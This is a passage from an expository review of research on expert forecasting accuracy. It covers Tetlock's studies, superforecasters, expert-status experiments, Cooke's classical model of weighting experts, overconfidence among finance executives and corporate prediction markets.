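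Open-mindedness could also lead experts to overestimate probabilities. When Tetlock asked experts to consider many detailed scenarios for whether Canada would break up, their probabilities, which should have totalled 1, added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once they had imagined it. The experts then adjusted their figures to total 1, but the exercise still left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

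A listener can look for some of these habits. Gardner and Tetlock say that hedgehogs were more likely to write "moreover" and foxes "however", and that hedgehogs more often called things certain or impossible. These are better clues than a job title, but a forecaster who learns that audiences reward them can easily imitate them without changing any probabilities.

Hedgehogs are also more useful in groups. Their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting Japan's economy for a Swiss bank, found that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong summarise the practice as asking four foxes,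 one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaging their forecasts. The hedgehogs' reputations matter little here, as long as their theories differ.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010) raises a more basic objection in *Judging Judgment*. He argues that Tetlock chose experts for their knowledge of facts about a region or subject, and that nobody should expect facts alone to produce forecasts. To predict human rights policy in China, for example, it may be better to ask someone who studies why governments in general tighten or loosen controls than a China specialist. Bueno de Mesquita has a stake in this argument because he builds forecasting models based on game theory, but the success of statistical models in Tetlock's own study is consistent with it. If he is right, the study shows the limits of one kind of credential and leaves open whether training in forecasting methods would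 be a better one.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Most of the book's questions closed within five years, which is short for technology forecasting. But in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked some experts to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. He asked whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a verified test and, in 1997 only, whether countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

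The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 participants specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, 11 counted as nuclear experts and nine as experts on borders, because they reported having written articles or analyses on the subject. The others were also highly educated, so this is again a comparison between specialists and well-informed generalists. All of them worked at roughly one country a minute. The table gives their average Brier scores next to those of a no-change forecast.

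| Subject and period | Specialists | Other participants | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than the others over every period. They gave countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the others. They gave countries that did not 9%, compared with 13% from the others, so they were not simply assigning higher probabilities to every country. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

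Specialists in secession and border disputes were no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. The specialists gave somewhat lower probabilities to the changes that took place, and pooling the generalists' forecasts worked slightly better than pooling the specialists'. Both groups beat the no-change forecast, so the outcomes were at least somewhat predictable.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two subjects differ because building a bomb depends on well-understood nuclear engineering, whereas political science has no comparable account of why borders move. That would be encouraging for technology forecasts, but engineering cannot be the whole explanation, because India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and the question in 1988 was whether it would openly arm itself. One successful forecaster combined technical knowledge with a judgment of what governments want,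 reasoning in 1997 that many states could build a bomb, that powerful forces deterred most of them, and that nationalism in South Asia and North Korea would outweigh sanctions.

The evidence is also weaker than the statistical tests suggest. Only three countries changed status, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate observations, even though one country's 5-, 10- and 25-year results overlap. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, which sceptics can object to. However, the specialists kept their advantage even when the researchers counted only the three countries that changed, so it is hard to attribute the result to easy questions.

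Luck could have reversed another of the specialists' successes. In 1997 nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used in that decade, the experts' combined Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We can't tell from one run of history whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

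### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, most of them between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could score well just by ruling out absurd outcomes.

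Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers online, with an average age of 40. About 57% had postgraduate training, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). The project beat the control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. Kokotajlo takes these figures to mean reductions in the Brier score.

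At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the next year. The title is an unusual credential because people earn it by forecasting accurately, which is also what others will rely on them to do. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas only about 2% would have done so if scores had been pure luck. Some of this consistency is probably due to their teammates, because team members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning, and teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

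Their advantage was large in practical terms. Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular volunteers looking 100 days ahead. Doug Lorch, the best of them in the second year, scored 0.14 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 93% confident on every yes-or-no question would score about the same.

### What predicted accuracy

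Past accuracy was the strongest single guide among those with a firm figure. Across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. By the formula from the previous section, the more accurate of two volunteers in one year would also be more accurate the next year about 73% of the time. Luck affects every year's scores, so a longer record should be a better guide.

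How people revised their forecasts probably comes second. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events over two years. The best forecasters spent more time deliberating and updating. Tetlock claims that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind that ratio and for a definition of the trait, but found neither. The ratio therefore deserves little weight, although it is plausible that this commitment is a stronger predictor than intelligence.

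Mellers and colleagues found that people who scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness forecast better, although Kokotajlo notes that intelligence was not the dominant factor. The forecasters were already well above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so range restriction probably weakened those correlations.

Education isn't among the main predictors that Mellers and colleagues identify. Range restriction is a weaker explanation here than it was for Tetlock's experts, since roughly four in ten volunteers had no postgraduate training. By contrast, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a training module of less than an hour, which taught people to reason about probabilities and avoid common biases, improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11% over an untrained control group in each of four years. Doctoral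 programmes take years, but few teach students to turn evidence into a probability and check it.

A statistical model that combined test scores, training, teamwork and behaviour had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, nearly the same as a year's track record. The model is less useful to an outsider, though, because it includes how much time people spent on their forecasts and how often they revised them, which an observer can know only after watching them forecast for a while. By then, some questions will have closed and the observer can begin to score the answers directly.

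*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) examined forecasting competitions at successive points in time. Psychological tests helped predict who would be accurate when there was little information on past performance, but past performance became the stronger predictor as more questions closed. Most people who forecast technology still have little recorded past performance, so tests would help most in judging them, but a listener is very unlikely to find a forecaster's score on a reasoning test.

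It is uncertain how far these findings apply to technology. Nearly all of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and Kokotajlo warns that geopolitical events become much harder to predict five or more years ahead. Some evidence suggests that the findings could carry over. People who were accurate on some of the tournament's varied questions tended to be accurate on others, and LeCompte reports that those of Tetlock's original experts who did better on short-term questions also did better on longer-term ones and outside their own field. But those longer-term questions seldom looked more than a few years ahead, and only later contests, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, directly compared superforecasters and experts on questions about AI.

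### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret information?

The project's most famous result comes from a comparison with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the group's probability. Tetlock, quoted by Kokotajlo, said that the Good Judgment Project outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25% or 30%. A less careful version of the result is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. If that were true of individuals, it would count strongly against credentials, since analysts have training, experience and privileged information.

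The comparison was therefore between two ways of combining many people's forecasts. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, first credited superforecasters with the win, but after discussion credited the project's best-performing aggregation method instead. The distinction matters because a good method can make a group much more accurate than its members. The project averaged its forecasts and then moved the average away from 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds separate evidence that justifies a probability of 70%. Their average is 70%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify about 84%.

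According to Tetlock, superforecasters beat the analysts' market by about the same margin as they beat the project's own prediction market, where ordinary volunteers traded. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, and secret information and professional experience gave the analysts no visible advantage over members of the public who followed the news. The project did better than both markets by choosing people by their records and combining their forecasts well, and an intelligence agency could do both with its own staff.

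The analysts' result may also understate the value of classified information, because the tournament needed questions whose answers would become public within months. Classified information may be more valuable on other questions, such as the state of a hidden weapons programme. Tetlock's earlier study found no benefit from access to classified information either, but it also relied on outcomes that researchers could check publicly.

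Being designated a top forecaster doesn't guarantee a good result in a new contest either. Leech and Yagudin mention a tournament run by CSET, a Washington research centre, in which a team that included Yagudin finished with a relative Brier score four times as good as that of a team of designated top forecasters. They say they know from experience that superforecasting is real, but they question how much better the best forecasters are than experts, and on which subjects.

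Some evidence does favour seniority. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were generally good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. The analysts tended to claim less certainty than their record justified, unlike Tetlock's experts, who were overconfident.

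These analysts covered a narrow set of countries and wrote forecasts as part of their job, so they may have had more of the feedback needed to turn experience into skill. Agencies may also promote people who forecast well, in which case rank would reflect a track record that outsiders cannot see. But unlike tournament participants, the analysts did not all answer the same questions, so some of the difference could come from what senior and junior staff were asked to write about. The result shows only that rank can be informative inside an organisation that routinely makes forecasts and checks whether they were right.

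## Experiments that compare experts' standing with their accuracy

The Canadian analysts were hard to compare because they answered different questions. In an experiment, everyone can answer the same questions. Researchers can also ask experts what they think of each other before anyone knows who is right, which lets them test reputation as well as credentials.

### Life scientists who rated each other

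In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested the "social expectation hypothesis", the belief that more experienced, better-qualified and more highly regarded experts give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, plant and animal health, and ecology. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

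Participants first told the group about their training, experience and current job. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone, including themselves, would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. The measure of a person's status was the average rating they received from the others.

The test had five to ten questions, with answers taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw the group's answers, in most cases discussed them with a facilitator, and answered again in private. The researchers scored each person by the average distance between best guess and truth, on a scale that kept a single wild guess from dominating the score.

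The experts largely agreed on who would do well. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 overall, and from 0.68 to 0.94 in the individual workshops. In two workshops most people were strangers, so they based their ratings on introductions of about a minute, but the correlations were still 0.68 and 0.85. Years of experience seem to have impressed people most, with correlations with peer ratings from 0.49 to 0.84. Publications and qualifications had a less consistent influence.

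Peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the table below, a negative correlation means higher-rated people were closer to the truth.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
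| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, track records (meaning publications, not scored forecasts) and experience are often poor guides to performance. Every group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but they think only a test could identify that person. But they correlated accuracy with peer ratings, not directly with qualifications, publications or years of experience. Their evidence about publications is therefore indirect, especially since publications were only weakly related to the ratings in some workshops.

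### Pooling the six workshops

A lack of significance means little in groups this small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.444 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the risk analysts' correlation after discussion had a magnitude of 0.441. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, the direction expected if higher-status experts are more accurate.

Burgman and colleagues did not combine the workshops, but the figures in the table are enough to do so. The pooled results given here are therefore a new calculation and not a finding of theirs. The usual method is to convert each correlation to Fisher's z,

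z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

and take an average in which each workshop of n people has a weight of n − 3. This gives larger workshops more influence. The average is then converted back to a correlation. Its standard error on the z scale is one divided by the square root of the total weight, which is 99 here.

The pooled correlation is −0.19 before discussion (95% interval −0.37 to 0.01) and −0.18 after it (−0.36 to 0.01). Both intervals only just include zero. By the arcsine formula used earlier, a correlation of this size gives the higher-rated of two experts about a 56% chance of being more accurate, with an interval from 50% to 62%. The workshop results are compatible with a weak benefit from status or none, but they make a strong benefit unlikely. Range restriction probably explains little of the correlation's weakness, because each group ranged from near-beginners to veterans.

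The workshops also offer a rough test of acquaintance. If experts learn about each other's competence by working together, ratings should predict accuracy better among colleagues than among strangers. Pooled in the same way, the correlation before discussion was −0.35 in the two workshops of strangers and −0.09 in the other four. After discussion, the figures were −0.17 and −0.19. Chance could easily produce these differences, so they don't show that strangers judge better. But they don't suggest that knowing people helped either, and Burgman and colleagues likewise report that familiarity made no qualitative difference to their results. A better test would record which participants knew each other and compare ratings between acquaintances with ratings between strangers in the same workshop.

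Discussion helped more reliably than status did, improving average accuracy in all six workshops. In every workshop except risk analysis, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as the initial answers of its most highly regarded member, or better. In risk analysis, that member was the second most accurate individual and narrowly beat the group. Several of the most experienced frog ecologists improved a great deal after they clarified the questions and heard other views. Their knowledge may have been of little use until they understood exactly what the questions meant, although a result from 13 people could easily be luck.

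All these questions already had answers, and an experienced quarantine officer may have seen similar figures before, whereas nobody has seen next decade's battery prices. If reputation is a weak guide to facts in people's own fields, it is probably not a strong guide to the distant future. It could be, though, if colleagues respect people more for good judgment about uncertain matters than for knowing particular quantities.

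### Economists who predicted an experiment

Predicting the result of an experiment is closer to forecasting, because the answer can't be looked up. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work under different incentives. Nearly 10,000 online workers had alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The 18 versions of the task differed in essentially one paragraph of instructions. Some offered money for points, some gave money to charity, and others only asked people to try hard.

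The academics learned the average scores in three versions and predicted those in the other 15. Workers scored 1,521 points without a bonus, 2,029 when they earned a cent for every 100 points, and 2,175 when they earned ten cents. DellaVigna and Pope couldn't leak the remaining results because they did not look at them until the academics had answered. They also paid five randomly chosen respondents up to $1,000 each, depending on accuracy.

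Several groups with less expertise took the same survey. The table gives the average error of individuals in each group, the error of the group's average forecast, and how well individuals ranked the 15 versions, measured by rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking).

| Group | Average individual error, in points | Error of the group's average forecast, in points | Average individual rank correlation |
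|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 |

Forecasters with more expertise made smaller errors but were no better at ranking the incentives. The academics' forecasts were somewhat closer than the undergraduates' and much closer than those of the online workers, whose average error was 60% larger than the academics'. But the online workers ranked the incentives as well as the academics did, and the workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics' average.

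The two results are consistent because many non-experts misjudged the general level of effort. A quarter of the online workers made forecasts that were, on average, at least 200 points too low. Someone whose forecasts were all exactly 200 points too low would have a large error but a perfect ranking. So the value of an expert depends on whether the question calls for a ranking, such as which of several battery programmes will achieve most, or a numerical estimate, such as when electric lorries will be cheaper than diesel ones.

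### Rank, citations and one good forecast

Among the academics, the usual credentials did not predict greater accuracy, and some were associated with slightly lower accuracy. Assistant professors' average error was 24 points smaller than associate professors' and 16 points smaller than full professors', though only the first difference is significant at the 5% level. Academics with ten times as many citations had errors about 10 points larger on average. When DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together, none had a significant effect.

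Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the most cited academics' performance in the survey. They didn't answer noticeably faster or less carefully than others, and the available measures of effort did not predict accuracy among academics.

Academics who had published on the topic of a particular incentive, such as charitable giving, were also no better than other academics at predicting its effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than 8 points, or 5% of the average error. Academics who had used the same online workforce in their own research did no better than those who had not.

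The academics, who specialize in human judgment, did not expect this. They predicted that the 15 most-cited participants would be more accurate than average and that PhD students would be less accurate. The most-cited group did slightly worse, if anything, and the students did equally well.

Accuracy on a single earlier question was more informative. One of the 15 versions paid four cents per 100 points, and forecasters could work out a good answer from the results for one and ten cents. Forecasters who were 100 points closer on that question were also closer on the others, by about 10 points among academics, 24 among students and 31 among online workers. DellaVigna and Pope then used this answer, along with measures such as effort and confidence, to select the most promising fifth of each group. The average forecast missed by 73 points among both the selected students, who included PhD students,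 and the selected online workers, compared with about 95 among the academics. However, DellaVigna and Pope could not use the same procedure to find a fifth of the academics who did better than the rest.

This failure probably occurred because the academics were similar in accuracy, so there was less to gain from choosing well among them. Their individual average errors had a standard deviation of 56 points, compared with 145 among online workers.

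Fifteen questions is also a short test. An academic's errors on two different versions correlated at only about 0.09, so much of any score was luck. A standard formula gives the expected correlation between people's scores on one test of k questions and another of the same length:

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 15 and r = 0.09, the test's reliability is 0.60. A signal that measured skill perfectly would correlate with test scores at about 0.77, the square root of 0.60. Luck can therefore shrink a real correlation by about a quarter, but it is unlikely to hide or reverse a strong one.

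The life scientists' tests were shorter still, averaging about eight questions. If their accuracy varied as much across questions as the economists' did, even a perfect signal would have reached a correlation of only about 0.66. The pooled correlation of −0.19 would then correspond to about −0.29 on a very long test, and to a 59% chance of picking the better expert by status. This estimate is more favourable to status, but it still wouldn't justify much confidence in it.

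Averaging more people's forecasts had a larger effect on accuracy than asking people of higher rank. The average error was 169 points for one academic's forecast, 114 for the average of five forecasts and 99 for the average of 20. The average of all 208 forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. On any one version, about 37% of academics typically beat the average, but few did so consistently across all 15 versions.

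Averaging can't remove a mistake that most people share. When the workers earned a bonus of one cent per 1,000 points, the academics expected them to score 1,657 on average, not much more than with no bonus. The workers scored 1,883. More than 40% of the academics were closer than the average forecast on this question, but neither rank nor citations would have helped a client identify them in advance.

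DellaVigna and Pope invited only people with whom at least one of them had some connection, so their study can't compare acquaintances with strangers. It does show that within the networks of two well-connected researchers, rank and citations didn't distinguish more accurate forecasters from less accurate ones.

### Professors compared with the public

In a newer study, experts as a group had a clearer advantage. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economics professors in Germany and about 1,000 members of the public to predict the results of a survey experiment. In that experiment, a representative sample of 3,133 people had said whether spending on schools should rise. One group received no information about current spending, another read that it was €7,300 per pupil per year, and a third could click to find out. The table compares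 each group's actual support for higher spending with the average forecasts.

| Survey group | Actual support | Professors' forecast | Public's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told the amount | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to see it | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors were closer on all three levels of support. They also predicted that telling people the amount would reduce support by 16 percentage points, close to the actual fall of 18, whereas the public expected a fall of only 6. The public did better at predicting the effect of letting people click to see the amount. It expected a fall of 7 points and the professors expected 12, while the actual fall was about 5. Only 23% of people clicked, so if reading the amount reduces support by 18 points, overall support should fall by about 4. The professors may have overestimated how many people would be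 curious about school budgets.

Repeating an earlier survey result would have beaten both groups' forecasts on the first question. In a similar survey in 2019, 78% of people who received no information had favoured higher spending. Forecasting the same figure again would have missed by one point, compared with 12 for the professors. Grewenig and colleagues told some members of the public about the 2019 result, the best evidence available, but most gave it little weight, and their average forecast rose only to 53%.

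Education did help among members of the public. People qualified to enter university predicted 52% support in the first group, while others predicted 44%. Those who said they used knowledge or deduction predicted 57%, compared with 44% for those who cited gut feeling. These differences are consistent with Armstrong's idea of a threshold.

The results for professors also fit that idea, but less convincingly. Education economists made almost the same predictions as their colleagues, so specialising in the subject did not appear to improve accuracy. But the study included only nine education economists, too few to detect a modest advantage. Grewenig and colleagues did not test whether more senior or more cited professors were more accurate. Their study therefore strengthens the case for asking an economist rather than a member of the public, but it does not show which economists are more accurate.

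### Does publishing on the topic help?

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examines a much wider range of social science forecasts than the experiments on pressing keys and school budgets. The forecasts come from an online platform where researchers post studies before the results are known. Between 2020 and 2024, the platform received 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, and the paper has results for 66 of those projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the relevant field did not increase accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate on average. Forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others, so past scores again helped predict accuracy.

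An important exception is a pair of tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly trends in areas such as life satisfaction and political polarisation for up to a year. According to UCLA Anderson Review, teams with a publication record on the topic were more accurate, but teams with more confidence in their own expertise were not. Teams that combined several disciplines also did better.

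This result deserves some weight because the forecasts were of real trends rather than experimental results. Someone who has published on polarisation may know how slowly it normally changes, which helps in predicting next year's figure but not in guessing how people will respond to an unfamiliar incentive. The signal is also publication on the exact subject of the forecast rather than general academic standing, so it would favour a little-known specialist in battery costs over a famous chemist who had never studied them.

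### Weighting experts by test scores

If standing is a weak guide and past answers are a better one, a client could test experts before relying on them. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke turned this idea into a formal method called the classical model, which Cooke and Colson (2015) outline in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*. Each expert answers the client's questions and about ten test questions from his or her own field. The experts don't know the test answers, but the analysts have them or will get them later. The analysts then combine the forecasts, giving more weight to experts who did better on the test.

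Experts answer with a range instead of a single number. They usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall below the lowest value on about 5% of questions, in each of the two intervals between the values on 45%, and above the highest on 5%.

The method scores calibration as a p-value. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines it as the level at which one would falsely reject the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities were accurate. Put more simply, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this badly calibrated through bad luck. To compute it, let s be the share of true answers that fell in each interval, p the expected share, and N the number of questions. The gap between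 the two is

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and the analyst compares this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For the first, one true answer falls below the range, four fall in the lower middle interval, five in the upper middle interval and none above. The gap is 1.5, and the calibration score is about 0.68. The second expert is overconfident and gives ranges that are too narrow. Three answers fall below the range, two in each middle interval and three above. The gap is 15.0, and the score is about 0.002.

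An expert could play it safe by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also scores informativeness, which rises as the ranges get narrower. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even if the overconfident expert in the example scored three times as high as the other on informativeness, that expert would receive less than 1% of the combined weight. A famous professor who gives overconfident ranges can therefore have almost no influence on the result.

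*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies that clients had commissioned between 2006 and 2015. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weighting.

A fairer test would use the questions the client cared about, but Colson and Cooke acknowledge that this is rarely possible. Clients typically consult experts because the answers are unknown, and they may stay unknown for years. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, describes how other researchers have instead split the test questions into two parts, using one to set the weights and the other to check them. With only about ten questions, each part has very few, so a disappointing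 result could reflect either a poor method or a short test.

Luck is a serious problem even with all ten. If ten experts were all perfectly calibrated, their p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, with the highest around 0.91 and the lowest around 0.09. The expert with the highest p-value would get about ten times the weight of the one with the lowest, despite being no better. Such uneven weighting does limited harm when all the experts are good, since almost any combination of their forecasts will be reasonable. It does more harm if it discards most of the opinions in a group whose errors would have cancelled out.

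The method may still suit experts better than DellaVigna and Pope's results suggest. They found no superior fifth of academics, but they judged academics by their best guesses, while Cooke's calibration score mainly penalises people who overstate their certainty. Experts with similar best guesses can give ranges of very different widths. An investor deciding whether to build a battery factory needs to know both the most likely price and how wrong that forecast could be.

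Applying the method to technology would require test questions whose answers will be known soon. Battery researchers could estimate next quarter's average cell price or the results of unpublished durability tests before forecasting prices in 2040. The client would still be assuming that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term forecasts. Getting experts to agree to be tested may be easier than it seems. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, only one of 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their answers.

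## How managers' and executives' forecasts have turned out

Cooke's method asks experts for a range and checks how often the true value falls inside it. Researchers at Duke University have given a similar test to financial executives at American companies. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011, in which most respondents were chief financial officers. Each quarter the researchers polled 2,000 to 3,000 executives, and usually 5% to 8% answered.

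The finance chiefs forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, over the next year. They gave a best guess, a low figure and a high figure. They thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the low figure and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding the high one. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

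Those forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and ten years contain only about ten separate annual returns. Even after allowing for this, the standard error is only about 8 percentage points, so bad luck can't explain the gap between 36% and 80%. Optimism can't explain it either, because returns fell below the range about as often as they rose above it (31% and 33% of the time).

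The ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of annual returns between 1950 and 2011 covered 42.2 points. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with data to 2017, found that the finance chiefs' best guesses were right on average. Benefits Canada, a trade publication, reports that the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, but that returns had a standard deviation of 17.1%, while the finance chiefs' answers implied only 5.5%. If returns follow a bell curve, a correctly centred range that narrow will contain about a third of them.

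The finance chiefs' best guesses also did not detectably predict which years would have good returns. Calibration is a fairer test, because a finance chief who knows nothing about next year's return can still look up how much returns usually vary.

### Does a more senior or better-educated manager do better?

The finance chiefs' credentials were a poor guide to which of them were well calibrated. Their ranges contained the actual return 38% of the time at companies with sales above $500 million and 34% of the time at smaller ones. Respondents with doctorates and those over 50 gave narrower ranges than others for returns over the next ten years, which suggests more overconfidence. However, only about 20 respondents to the education question had doctorates, and the p-value for the doctorate result is 0.09. Neither age nor education had a significant effect on the one-year ranges.

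Ben-David and colleagues note that the finance chiefs were about as overconfident as the people in laboratory studies, most of them students. The questions differed, so this doesn't show that students would have matched them on the stock market, but it gives no sign that a career in finance teaches people how uncertain their forecasts are. Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. Asked how many years it would take $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year, 54% of respondents came within a year of the right answer, 20, and the rest were no more overconfident about the stock market.

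Finance chiefs may also be overconfident about their own companies' projects, which they know far more about than the stock market. In 2007 the researchers asked them for ranges for the returns on that year's investments. These ranges implied a standard deviation of only 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for returns on invested capital at listed American companies. The comparison is rough, and the researchers never saw how the projects turned out. But finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market tended to do the same for their own projects, which suggests that the narrow ranges came from habit rather than inside knowledge.

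Promotion may favour overconfident managers. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job, while others end up in the middle. Suppose cautious and bold managers both earn an average return of 10%, but with a standard deviation of 10 points for the cautious and 30 for the bold. A company that promotes anyone who earns more than 40% will promote about 16% of the bold managers and 0.1% of the cautious ones, though neither group is better at choosing projects.

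Feedback helps somewhat. Boutros and colleagues found that finance chiefs widened their ranges considerably after a return fell outside them. But the ranges stayed far too narrow overall, even though the respondents forecast the same index each time and could see the result within a year.

### Prediction markets inside companies

A manager's experience may be more useful on questions about sales and deadlines. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets in which employees of Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials, bet on such questions with play money. (The published version calls Koch "Firm X".) The table compares the markets with forecasts by the companies' own experts. A ratio below 1 means the market had the smaller mean squared error.

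| Company and subject | Source of the expert forecast | Market's error divided by expert's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly car sales | Official sales forecaster | 0.74 |
| Google, demand for products | Expert who set the ranges for bets | 0.73 |
| Koch, economic figures | Expert who set the ranges for bets | 0.92 |
| Koch, economic figures | Expert who set a single threshold | 0.91 |

The markets were more accurate every time, but squaring the errors exaggerates the difference. A ratio of 0.74 means that the typical error was about 14% smaller. The experts at Google and Koch divided the possible outcomes into ranges that they considered equally likely but made no formal forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred a forecast from the boundaries. Traders could see those boundaries before betting, so they started with the expert's opinion and could add to it.

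Ford offers a cleaner test, because very few traders could see the official forecast and the company took that forecast seriously when planning production. But the data cover only six models over 13 weeks, and a difference in accuracy that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The best combination of the two forecasts gave substantial weight to the official one, so Ford's forecaster had information that the market's forecast did not reflect. As with the economists who predicted effort, part of the markets' advantage probably came from pooling many opinions rather than from any weakness in the experts.

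### Optimism about their own deadlines

Google's markets are the most relevant to technology forecasts, since many of them were about whether a product would launch on time or reach a certain quality. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier analysis of the same data, examined questions with two possible answers, one better for Google than the other. On average, trades implied a 46% chance of the better outcome, but it happened only 20% of the time.

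This optimism was strongest about whether projects would finish on schedule. Employees showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products and were slightly too pessimistic about outside events that affected the company. They were therefore most overoptimistic about the outcomes they had most control over and, presumably, knew most about.

Neither a project's team members nor their friends made reliably better or worse bets than other traders. The friends bet more optimistically than others, and team members appeared to do the same, although the result for team members could be chance. Programmers in general earned higher returns, so technical knowledge seems to have helped.

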